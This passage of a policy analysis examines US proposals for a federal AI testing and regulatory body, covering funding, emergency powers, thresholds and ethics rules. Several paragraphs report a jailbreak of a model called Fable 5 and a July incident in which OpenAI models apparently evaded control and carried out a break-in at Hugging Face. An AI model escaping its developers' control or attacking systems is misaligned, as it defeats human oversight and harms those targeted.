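That protects candor, but it could keep evidence of a serious danger from a regulator. Suppose CAISI tests a model under a voluntary agreement and finds that it can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The firewall would cover the documents and model weights that the company supplied. It is unclear whether it would also cover CAISI's own test results, which CAISI produced using what the company supplied. The company's lawyers would surely argue that it did. If Congress had also passed the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce might have to decide on an emergency order without the government's best evidence. Congress could fix this with an exception for imminent catastrophic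 risk, though companies would then be somewhat less candid.

The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have one center partner with industry to make AI systems more reliable and also license outside evaluators, review their findings about developers, and refer violations to the Attorney General. The draft has almost the same firewall as the House bill. Read literally, the firewall could cover audit material that developers hand over, which would stop the government from using that material to enforce the audit rules. This is presumably a drafting error, but it is the kind that happens when one office has to both keep developers' information confidential and inspect them.

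### An under secretary for AI security

Seven weeks later, the same sponsors proposed giving enforcement to a new official rather than to CAISI. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write rules for developers' risk frameworks, license outside evaluators, and receive reports of serious incidents. The bill does not mention CAISI. If it also passed, CAISI could carry on as a partner without taking part in enforcement.

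Both officials would answer to the Secretary of Commerce, so this separation holds only below the Secretary's level. The Secretary would sign any emergency order but also has the job of promoting American business.

The Secretary alone would appoint this under secretary, which is unusual because most under secretaries need Senate confirmation. Under the Constitution, the president nominates the most senior federal officers and the Senate confirms them, but Congress can let the head of a department appoint less senior ones. The Secretary could presumably dismiss the appointee too, since the power to appoint normally includes the power to remove. The bill sets no term of office and no limits on dismissal.

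Appointing the director without Senate confirmation could save months, which matters for an office that must issue rules within 180 days. But senators would lose the chance to ask about a candidate's ties to AI companies at a public hearing. Quick appointments also do not guarantee stability. CAISI's directors need no confirmation, yet the Commerce Department went through two choices for the job between April and July.

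An earlier bill, introduced in December 2024 by Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan, would also have used the Commerce Department. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office there to review the most powerful models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers. Four of the five senators had published a framework that April that left the location open, with the Department of Energy and a new agency among the options. The bill lapsed within weeks of its introduction, when that Congress ended.

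People keep proposing the Commerce Department because it has some expertise in testing, through NIST, and some experience of stopping things, through export controls. The events of June are a reason to doubt how well it combines the two.

### A board of experts, or the Department of Energy

Senator Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would put an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST. The directors of NIST, CISA and the NSA and the secretaries of Commerce and the Treasury would each choose at least one member. The Commerce Secretary would add people from outside government, including testing specialists, technical experts from AI developers, and technical experts with no ties to those developers. Warner has also proposed an AI Safety Board in a separate bill.

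Members would serve terms of up to three years, renewable once, and elect their own chair for a single two-year term. If a member left early, the chair would nominate a replacement and the other members would vote. The only grounds for removal the bill mentions are breaching the board's conflict-of-interest policy and being unable to see classified information.

A board like this would be harder to capture than a single official, because no one person would choose all its members. Its members would also know things that nobody in government knows. However, employees of AI companies would help decide which capabilities count as dangerous, perhaps including those of their own employers' models.

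The board would write recommended practices and work out how to test for dangerous capabilities, but it would have no power over companies. Elsewhere, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The Attorney General would enforce this requirement, and developers that did not comply could face fines of at least $100,000 a day.

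Warner's board could give technical advice as designed, but Congress would have to change how its members are appointed before making it a regulator. Only the president, a court or the head of a department can appoint someone who exercises significant federal authority, and the directors of NIST, CISA and the NSA are none of these. Members elected by the existing board would raise the same objection.

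The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would use the Department of Energy instead, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, reused the bill's testing program in her own broader draft. The department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons and some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and it has many staff with security clearances. No civilian agency is better placed to test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear device.

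The case is weaker for cyberattacks, and weaker still for models that escape their developers' control, which no one has traditionally specialized in. The weapons laboratories are also secretive, for good reason, which may disappoint people who want the institute to publish more. The department would also have a conflict of interest, because it would be inspecting companies whose models its laboratories use in their research.

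### What is left of independent commissions

An independent commission used to be the standard American protection against political interference. Several members, usually from both parties, served fixed, overlapping terms, and the president could dismiss them only for serious faults. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court took away most of that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

The case began when President Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. Since 1914, the law had allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office" (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The administration accused her of none of these, and told her only that keeping her was inconsistent with its priorities. A lower court ruled for her, relying on *Humphrey's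 Executor*, a unanimous 1935 decision. The justices in that case had upheld the same limit because they thought the commission's work was more like that of a court or a legislature than that of the executive.

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court voted six to three to overrule its 1935 decision. It held that Congress may not protect the heads of agencies that exercise executive power from dismissal at will, according to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* says this applies even to agencies with several members. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that such agencies are not "independent" in the sense of being "free of the President", as quoted in McGraw Hill's *Trump v. Slaughter Supreme Court Ruling Explained* (2026).

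On the same day, however, the Supreme Court let Lisa Cook stay on as a Federal Reserve governor in *Trump v. Cook*. Trump had tried to remove her over alleged false statements on mortgage agreements, and a district court had blocked the removal while her lawsuit continued (Paul, Weiss, *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence*). Four justices dissented, the ABA Journal reported. Two thought the Court had taken up the case too early, and the other two thought the majority was wrong.

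An AI institute could not count on the same treatment. In a 2025 order, the Court described the Federal Reserve as "uniquely structured" and linked it to the national banks of the early republic, and an AI regulator would have no such history.

If Congress created a commission with power to license evaluators or halt models, the president could fire its members for a decision he disliked. Congress could still require Senate confirmation, technical qualifications, recorded votes and published reasons. These would help by making interference more visible and embarrassing, but a determined president could still interfere. A commission also needs enough members to hold a vote. The National Labor Relations Board lost its quorum in early 2025 after Trump fired one of its members, and a similar loss could stop a commission from acting in an emergency.

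If a body only tests and advises, Congress might still be able to protect its director from dismissal, because the body arguably exercises no executive power. Nobody has tested this since the ruling, and some of the Court's language is broad. Roberts wrote, "[T]he President may remove his subordinates at will" (quoted in HR Law Watch's *Supreme Court Affirms Presidential Power to Fire Executive Agency Officials at Will*, 2026).

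Congress could also put an evaluator in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress and whose head the president cannot fire. The FRONTIER Act already gives that office a yearly report on whether the licensed evaluators are independent of the AI industry. An evaluator there could publish whatever it found but could not issue orders to companies. It might also struggle to get the classified help that CAISI receives from other agencies.

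This gives Congress a reason besides candor to put testing and regulation in separate offices. Testers in an office that does both would probably lose any protection from dismissal they could otherwise have had.

### What the money would buy

CAISI had a $10 million appropriation for fiscal 2026 and part of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, so IFP estimates its total resources at about $15 million. The House bill's $20 million a year is less than the $27 million the president requested for fiscal 2027.

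Obernolte called that level "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the office needed. Babin also favored a higher figure but did not want the question to delay the bill, Roll Call reported. The draft Great American AI Act includes the larger sum, $100 million a year for three years, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

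IFP's cost model can convert these sums into staff numbers. It assumes a salary of $195,200 and a full cost of about $350,000 per technical employee. It adds 10% for other overhead, then 10% of the new total for contracts and grants and 8% of it for computing. Each employee therefore takes up about $454,000 of the budget.

| Annual sum | Source of the figure | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | 22 |
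| $20 million | House bill | 44 |
| $27 million | President's request for fiscal 2027 | 59 |
| $80 million | British institute's budget, at American costs | 176 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for everything in the AI Action Plan | 185 |
| $100 million | Withdrawn amendment and Great American AI Act draft | 220 |

These are rough estimates. IFP applies one salary to everyone, which is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers, and an office that tests AI agents heavily might spend far more than 8% on computing. The British figure is CAISI's appropriation multiplied by eight, the ratio ABC News gave. The $100 million in the draft would also have to cover licensing evaluators and the new reporting rules, so not all of the 220 people would test models.

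Still, the differences are large enough that they would remain even if the figures were well off. IFP also estimated that a minimal CAISI would cost $26 million a year. It could run basic tests on new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, but it would have to drop many secondary tasks and would have little time to work with industry or allies. The House bill would not fund even that, and the committee added new duties without adding money.

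The British institute's absolute budget is a better guide for CAISI than its share of government spending, because testing a model costs about the same whatever the size of the government doing it. By that measure, $80 million to $100 million looks reasonable and $20 million looks too low. IFP also calculates that CAISI would get $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on this work as Britain does, but that is not a sensible target.

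People also disagree about whom the office could hire. Under the House bill, the Secretary could recruit up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. Other staff would receive ordinary federal pay.

A cap of 15 would be tolerable with a budget of $20 million. IFP assumes six to ten technical employees for each support employee, so the office would have about 40 technical staff and could offer the special terms to more than a third of them. With $100 million it would have nearly 200, and the cap would cover fewer than one in twelve. Raising the budget without lifting the cap would therefore leave most of the new posts hard to fill. Obernolte also offered and then withdrew an amendment on this. NIST's statute already contains the same limit, which the draft Great American AI Act would delete. Another bill in Congress, S. 3952,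 has a section on expanding the authority to hire such experts.

### Annual appropriations or company fees

An office that depends on annual appropriations has to stay on good terms with the people who control them. For CAISI, these are the White House, which proposes a budget, the committees in Congress that decide on one, and NIST's own leaders. IFP estimates that about 70% of NIST's $1.1 billion laboratory research account is flexible, and suggests that NIST's leaders move some of it to CAISI. That would help the office quickly, but the leaders could also move money out of CAISI, and they would not have to give the true reason.

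One advantage of appropriations is that elected politicians review the spending every year. An office that can examine the most valuable products in the economy should have to justify itself to somebody, though supporters of a strong institute sometimes treat this review as a nuisance.

Fees would make the companies that create the risk pay for checking it, and the institute's income could grow with the industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, although Congress still decides each year how much it may spend. The Food and Drug Administration gets close to half of its money from company fees. It negotiates its performance goals with the industry every five years, when the fee program comes up for renewal, and critics think this gives drug companies too much say over how fast it works.

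The FRONTIER Act would require large frontier developers to register each year and pay a very small fee, enough to cover the cost of administering the registration. A developer that failed to pay would owe $10,000 for each day of delay. The fee would not pay for writing rules, licensing evaluators or reading incident reports, and the bill authorizes no appropriation for these tasks either.

Even the registration fees might not reach the Under Secretary. Federal agencies normally have to pass what they collect to the Treasury unless a law allows them to keep it, and nothing in the bill does. The new official would have to write three sets of regulations in 180 days with no identified source of money for staff. The lack of an appropriation would harm the office's independence, because the Under Secretary would have to ask the Secretary of Commerce for a share of money that Congress had provided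 for something else. The fee itself does little harm to that independence because it is so small.

The Great American AI Act draft goes much further and would let the center's director charge large developers and licensed evaluators enough to recover the full cost of the center's work, after proposing the fees publicly and taking comments. The money would go into a separate fund, which the director could spend without waiting for Congress. This would protect the center from a hostile budget committee and keep it open during a government shutdown.

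Funding the office through industry fees would create two new problems. First, if the office depended on license fees, it would lose income whenever it revoked an evaluator's license, and money should not influence that decision. Second, few companies would be paying. If six companies, the number that signed the September accord, split $100 million equally, each would pay about $17 million. Google would barely be affected, but a developer with just over $500 million in annual revenue, the draft's threshold for a large company, would pay more than 3% of its revenue. A fee proportional to revenue or AI spending would be fairer, but most of the money would then come from two or three companies, and the office's income would depend on how well they were doing.

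The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's funding arrangement looks like the best model for the regulator. Companies would pay under a formula they could not negotiate, and Congress would set the total. General taxation should pay for testing as long as it remains voluntary, because a fee would discourage companies from taking part.

IFP also recommends the EPIC Act, a bill to create a nonprofit foundation through which companies and philanthropies could support NIST's work, including fellowships and joint projects at CAISI. The foundation would bring in money and talent that Congress has not provided. Unlike a compulsory fee, though, company donations can stop at any time. If AI developers became major donors, CAISI would have a reason to please them when testing their models.

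## What should the institute be able to decide about a model?

The plans range from a bill that would let the institute give advice and test models with developers' consent to bills that would let an official order a model off the market. None of the main bills would make developers wait for government approval before every release. The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed emergency power, but some of its definitions are looser than they look. Officials could narrow the Act's coverage but not widen it.

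### From publishing advice to approving releases

The table lists seven powers from weakest to strongest. A plan can include a strong power without all the weaker ones.

| Power | What the government could do | Plans that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish methods | Recommend tests that developers may ignore | House CAISI bill |
| Test by consent | Examine models that developers choose to share | House CAISI bill, Executive Order 14409 |
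| Demand access | Examine a model before release even if the developer objects | Warner's two bills, Hawley-Blumenthal |
| Require outside assessment | Make developers hire an evaluator | FRONTIER Act, Amodei's outline, Anthropic's draft bill |
| Set binding standards | Say what precautions a developer must take | FRONTIER Act (in part), Lieu, Thune-Klobuchar-Cruz |
| Suspend in an emergency | Order a developer to stop or restrict a model | FRONTIER Act, Lieu; Anthropic's draft, through a judge |
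| Require approval | Keep every covered model off the market until officials agree | None of the main bills; Thune-Klobuchar-Cruz comes closest |

Senator Warner's Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act would give the NSA 21 days with a model, after which the agency would send the developer security guidance that the developer could ignore. The law firm King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* calls this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". Under the text introduced in the Senate, a developer that skipped the checkpoint would have seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over before the government sued. The minimum fine would be about $36.5 million over a year. That could ruin a startup but would have little effect on Google unless a court set the fine well above the minimum.

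Warner's other bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would give an AI Safety Board 45 days. Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent on September 29, but Ted Cruz blocked it by objecting (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would enforce access more strictly, by barring developers from deploying a model unless they took part in the Energy Department's testing program. Developers that took part could still release a model that did badly in the tests. Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI warned that "pre-deployment testing is important, but it is not enough", and urged lawmakers to add reporting of harms after release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

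The draft from Senators Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz would go further than access. It would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of some models it considered unsafe, though companies could challenge a decision in federal court. Rozen (2026) reported these terms in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, citing unnamed Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a version in which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps.

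The terms may have changed since. The senators had published no text by mid-September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), and the talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). They also had not settled who would run the tests. Senator Cantwell wanted scientists at the national laboratories to do it.

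A duty of care is flexible, which is useful when the technology changes every few months. But developers must work out what "reasonable" means, and may learn in court that they guessed wrong. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups have asked Senate leaders for mandatory standards set by "the government, not AI companies".

Representative Lieu's bill, co-sponsored by Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas, mainly concerns shutdowns. Developers of the most powerful models would have to build in a "kill switch" or pay up to $2 million a day. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control, and a company that disobeyed would owe up to $20 million a day. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026),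 CISA would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers. That discretion would let the rules keep up with the technology, but it would also give an agency most of the decisions Congress has found difficult.

### How long the testers would get

Warner's bills would allow 21 and 45 days, and Trump's June order allows up to 30. A longer deadline would not give the institute more testers. Suppose it has 40 technical staff, roughly what the House CAISI bill would pay for, and six companies each release four major models a year. The institute could then spend about 20 staff-months on each of the 24 models, whatever the deadline. That is enough for about 29 people to work for three weeks, or seven people for three months.

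A short deadline would leave the institute understaffed when several models arrive at once. If two companies submitted models in the same week, the institute would need 58 people to meet a 21-day deadline, and it would have 40. A longer deadline would let it spread out the work and run slower tests, such as watching volunteers attempt laboratory tasks with a model's help. On these assumptions, 45 days looks better than 21, but doubling the staff would help more than extending the deadline.

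Dario Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is instead meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at increasing speed. A company with a much stronger new model would have to wait that long before using it to help build the next one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) combines this "speed limit" with risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and measures to pace the development of frontier AI. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers "both infeasible and undesirable".

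Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, notes that this falls well short of the proposed law. The gap is understandable, since a company that waits alone loses ground to rivals that don't. Anthropic also said it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company was obeying a legal wait, because its engineers can use a new model internally without announcing it. Enforcing the wait therefore depends heavily on having evaluators inside the companies.

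### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

Under the U.S. House bill, a frontier developer is any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning and other substantial changes made after the original training run. The printed text has "10✖26", which literally means 260, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office confirms that the sponsors mean 10^26.

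Two higher tiers depend on revenue and AI spending. A frontier developer counts as large if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. For a very large developer, the thresholds are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. A company must meet both thresholds to move up a tier, as these three invented developers show.

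| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used for its largest model | 2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^27 |
| Revenue over 36 months | $30 million | $3 billion | $60 billion |
| AI spending over 36 months | $6 billion | $12 billion | $90 billion |
| Tier | Frontier | Large | Very large |
| Main duties | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Alder's duties, plus a public risk framework, a yearly audit, registration and quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | Birch's duties, plus continuing assessment by a licensed outside evaluator |

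Birch has spent enough for the top tier but has not earned enough. Alder is more worrying because it has spent $6 billion and may have one of the best models in the world, yet it would need no risk framework or audit. If it used the model only internally, it would have nothing to report until something went wrong. A well-funded research company with no product could easily be in this position. The revenue test is presumably meant to protect small businesses, and a business that can spend $6 billion is not small. Congress could drop the test and rely on spending.

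If Alder belonged to a rich parent company, the parent's revenue might put Alder in a higher tier. But the bill defines affiliates as companies that control one another "through an intermediary", which seems to leave out a parent that owns its subsidiary directly. This looks like a drafting error.

The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but could not lower them. The bill tells the Under Secretary to take account of advances in efficiency, which is odd, because they are the best reason to lower the computing threshold. Suppose a developer needs 3 × 10^26 operations today to train a model that can help design a pathogen, and the computing needed for the same capability halves each year. After two years, a developer would need only 0.75 × 10^26 operations. A newcomer could then build an equally dangerous model without becoming a frontier developer.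 The newcomer would have no duty to report an incident, and the Secretary of Commerce could not issue an emergency order against it.

The one-way rule has some advantages. The leading companies keep using more computing power, so their newest models would stay well above the threshold. Small developers would know that only Congress could bring them under the law. And by the time a capability became cheap, defenders would have had a couple of years to prepare for it. This last advantage is stronger for cyberattacks, where companies can fix the flaws that models find, than for biological weapons, where a defense may take much longer.

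Warner's first bill avoids the problem because it defines a frontier model by what it can do. It covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" strong performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety. This definition does not go out of date, but a developer may not know whether its model qualifies until someone tests it. A sensible compromise would be to keep the computing threshold as the default and let the institute add a smaller model if tests show it is dangerous.

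### What would count as an emergency

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last 45 days and a final order 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order based on new findings. The Secretary could cut off particular customers or uses and leave the rest of the service running. A company that broke an order would owe up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

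For a risk to count as catastrophic, the feared deaths, injuries or damage must come from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

- It gives help that is not publicly available to someone developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
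- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The bill is unclear about whether to count help that a rival's model already offers. Anthropic argued in June that other public models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. Under the first item, a company could say that such help is "publicly available". But the bill's separate exclusion for information available elsewhere applies only if the source is "other than a foundation model", which suggests that a rival's chatbot should not count as a public source. Congress should say which reading it means. Not counting rivals' chatbots is better policy, since otherwise each company could excuse its own model by pointing to the others.

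The bill's definition of an imminent catastrophic risk sets no time limit or minimum probability. It defines the term as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is already a risk of harm rather than the harm itself. Read literally, this means the risk has to exist now, but the disaster may be years away. A model on sale today with a material chance of causing a disaster in 2030 would arguably qualify. A company would reply that Congress must have meant something by "imminent", and a court might well agree.

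The licensed evaluators who assess very large developers would apply a separate test. They would ask whether a developer's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but might help someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. If officials value each life at $10 million, the epidemic would cost $10 trillion. If its probability is 0.1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, but at 1% the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. Nobody can measure the chance of such an event precisely enough to tell 0.1% from 1%, so two competent evaluators could easily reach opposite answers.

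Even with better measurement, the test would let a developer skip a $1 million safeguard that could remove most of the danger from a model with $50 billion in benefits and a $10 billion expected loss. The more useful a model is, the more risk its developer could leave in place. A better rule would also require developers to adopt any safeguard whose cost is small compared with the risk it removes.

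If a model failed the test, the evaluator would recommend corrections, and the developer would have to explain what it planned to do about them. But the bill has no penalty for inadequate precautions alone. The Under Secretary might be able to fill this gap by regulation, since the licensing rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action". Otherwise a model could fail the test and stay on sale until the danger was great enough for an emergency order.

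### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Anthropic's draft bill uses nearly the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as the FRONTIER Act, which does not count a fall in share prices as damage. Critics say the draft lets technology companies set "acceptable body counts", according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), which relays a Politico report.

This criticism is partly unfair, because the government could act on a foreseeable risk and would not have to wait for 50 people to die. But the critics are right that the thresholds exclude some harms. If officials expected a model to help someone poison 40 people, they could not use the emergency power.

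Anthropic and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act evidently think the thresholds are reasonable, and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses the same figures. The best defense of them is that the power to shut down a product used by hundreds of millions of people should be reserved for disasters, and that ordinary law can deal with lesser harms. Without a high threshold, an official could treat almost any misuse of a chatbot as an emergency. The exact figures are arbitrary, as any would be.

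It is much harder to say whether anyone could show in advance that a model meets these thresholds. Tests can show that a model helps a novice through some of the steps of making a pathogen. To estimate from this whether the model puts more than 50 people at risk, officials have to guess how many people would try, how many would succeed, and how far the disease would spread. The billion-dollar threshold is somewhat easier to apply to cyberattacks because there are precedents, such as the 2017 NotPetya attack, which US officials estimated caused about $10 billion in damage.

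Two events in 2026 suggest how the thresholds might work. By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak of Fable 5 would fall far short of them. The July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face is a harder case. OpenAI's models did two of the three listed things, evading control and carrying out a cyberattack, but nobody has reported damage anywhere near $1 billion. The Secretary would have had to argue that the next escape could be far worse, which is plausible but would rest more on judgment than on measurement.

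The FRONTIER Act handles this kind of case better through its incident reports, which have a lower threshold. A developer would have to report a loss of control, or the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours even if it caused no damage. OpenAI would probably have had to report the July incident, but this would not have automatically led to a shutdown.

Good testing methods would make an emergency finding easier to defend, but the bill gives the Secretary a reason not to publish any. Staff must apply relevant methods to the model before the Secretary makes the finding for a final order, but only if the Secretary has published such methods. Congress could remove this incentive by requiring the institute to publish methods for each of the three kinds of incident by a fixed date.

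The thresholds may also limit the government less than companies hope. The FRONTIER Act's ban on using other powers covers only restrictions based on an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials might still be able to use export controls if they described the danger as less than catastrophic.

### Training, internal use and release

One of the OpenAI models in the July break-in was unreleased, and the plans differ on whether they cover models before release.

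| Plan | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Emergency orders | Emergency orders, risk summaries and outside assessment | Emergency orders and public reports |
| Warner's Secure AI Development Act | No | No | Access 21 days before |
| Hawley-Blumenthal | No bar | No bar | Only for developers in the testing program |
| Lieu | Depends on CISA's rules | Depends on CISA's rules | Shutdown orders |
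| Thune-Klobuchar-Cruz, as reported | Duty of care in design | No specific power | Power to block |
| Amodei's outline | Power to block risky training | Wait before a model helps build the next | Risk assessment |

The FRONTIER Act grants the broadest authority of the bills here, but its authority over training is weaker than it appears. A model becomes a frontier model only after its training has passed 10^26 operations, so a company could argue that the Secretary has no power over a run that is still below that threshold. The bill also covers only models made available or used in commerce, which might exclude a model still in training. Congress could fix both problems by covering any run that a developer plans to take past the threshold.

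ARI and the other groups want evaluations before internal as well as external deployment. This seems right for the most capable models, because a company's engineers may give a new model access to valuable systems months before any customer sees it. But developers produce too many internal versions for the institute to review them all. It could instead review a model when the company first lets it act with little supervision, or first uses it to develop other models.

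The strongest power would be to require approval before release. Supporters can argue that the developer knows the most about a model and should have to show that it is safe, as drug companies do. But nobody can yet say what a developer would have to show, and an official who expects blame for a disaster but no credit for a useful product will tend to refuse. A small office could also delay releases across the whole industry.

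The case for requiring approval is much stronger when a developer plans to publish a model's weights. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on computers it controlled. A model run this way can still do permanent harm before anyone stops it, but once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot switch off their copies at all. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted with them, but it would not retrieve those copies. If Congress wants to try requiring approval anywhere, it should start with the release of weights for the most dangerous models.

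## How can the institute's own staff and leaders be kept free of conflicts of interest?

An emergency order against one frontier model could cost its developer billions and send customers to its rivals, so it matters what the officials behind it own and where they hope to work next. Federal law deals fairly well with officials who hold shares in the companies they judge, as long as nobody waives the rules. It is weaker on officials who want jobs at those companies, and it barely covers political pressure. Congress could fix much of this in the statute creating the institute, but the strictest rules would exclude many people who know how to test a model.

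### How an interest reaches a decision

| Route | How it could affect a decision | What federal law does now |
|---|---|---|
| Shares or options | A tester gains if a rival's model stays off the market | Bars the tester from taking part, unless someone waives the ban |
| Hope of a job | A tester goes easy on a likely employer | Bars taking part once job talks begin |
| Industry experts on boards | Members choose tests that suit their employers | Depends on the members' legal status |
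| Donated computing or model access | The institute avoids annoying a donor | Little |
| A department that promotes AI | Leaders dislike bad news about American models | Nothing |
| Government as a customer | Agencies want a clean result for a model they already use | Little |
| White House pressure | Staff soften or delay a finding | Little |

Ethics law mostly misses conflicts that arise from industry promotion, purchasing and political pressure, because these need not involve an official's own money. For example, the Commerce Department has been under orders since July 2025 to run an American AI Exports Program, which promotes complete packages of American AI abroad, according to Akin's *Promoting The Export Of The American AI Technology Stack (Trump EO Tracker)* (2025).

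The institute could come to depend on the companies in subtle ways. ABC News reported that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. OpenAI may just want a competent tester, but staff at a small office will notice which of the companies they test is lobbying for their budget. Donated computing is easier to avoid, since the institute could normally buy its own. In IFP's cost model, computing would take only about $1.4 million of a $20 million budget.

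### What the law requires, and where it leaks

18 U.S.C. § 208 makes it a crime for executive-branch employees to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that affects their financial interests. The interests of a spouse, minor child or business partner count as the employee's own, as do those of any organization the employee works for or is negotiating with about a job. Advice and recommendations count as taking part, so a tester can break the law without making the final decision.

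An evaluator who owns shares in one developer cannot test its models. She may also have to avoid work on its closest rivals, because an order against a rival could raise the value of her shares. With only five or six companies at the frontier, a single holding could keep her out of most of the institute's work.

The official who appointed an employee can waive the ban by deciding in writing, and in advance, that the interest is "not so substantial" as to affect the employee's work. The test is easier for outside experts on federal advisory committees, who can get a waiver if the government's need for them outweighs the potential conflict. Presidents have delegated their own power to grant waivers to agency heads and, for many White House staff, to the White House Counsel. The people who grant waivers therefore tend to want the appointee to start work.

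A sensible middle course is to waive the ban for general policy but still keep the official out of decisions about particular companies. Agencies often do this, according to *18 U.S.C. § 208* from the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees these rules.

The public can see a waiver only by asking the agency for it, and the agency may withhold parts. In 1989 Congress told agencies to send their waivers to the ethics office, which had to make them all available to the public. About five months later, Congress replaced that rule with release on request.

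Temporary officials known as special government employees, who may work for the government for up to 130 days in any 365-day period, face looser conflict-of-interest rules. Section 208 still applies to them, but section 209, which stops outsiders from paying officials for their government work, does not. A company can therefore keep paying their salaries.

Section 207 restricts former government employees. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws* (2012), they may never represent a private party on a matter that involves identified parties and that they personally worked on in government. The ban lasts two years for matters that were only under their official responsibility. Senior officials also may not lobby their former colleagues for one year.

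These rules all limit speaking to the government for someone else. They don't stop a tester from joining the company whose model she tested last week and advising it behind the scenes. Congress has gone further for banks by requiring senior examiners to wait a year before taking a paid job at a bank they were responsible for examining.

### The waivers for David Sacks

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, advised the White House on AI and cryptocurrency from January 2025 as a special government employee while remaining a partner in his investment firm, Craft Ventures. The White House signed a waiver for his crypto work on March 5, 2025, after he and Craft had sold more than $200 million in crypto assets, at least $85 million of it his own. According to the waiver, as quoted in a letter from Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren (Senate Banking Committee, 2025), his remaining holdings in private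 crypto companies were under 3.8% of his investment assets and too small to affect his work.

A percentage of net worth is a poor measure of a rich official's conflict of interest. For someone with $1 billion, 3.8% is $38 million, and most people would think that is enough to influence someone.

The White House posted a second memo, on AI, in June 2025. According to Axios (2025), Sacks was then apparently selling his stakes in AI developers and large data-center companies, including xAI and Meta. In December he and Craft still had more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Kathleen Clark, an expert on government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers". Sacks replied that he had sold holdings worth hundreds of millions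 of dollars at a substantial cost to himself, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers.

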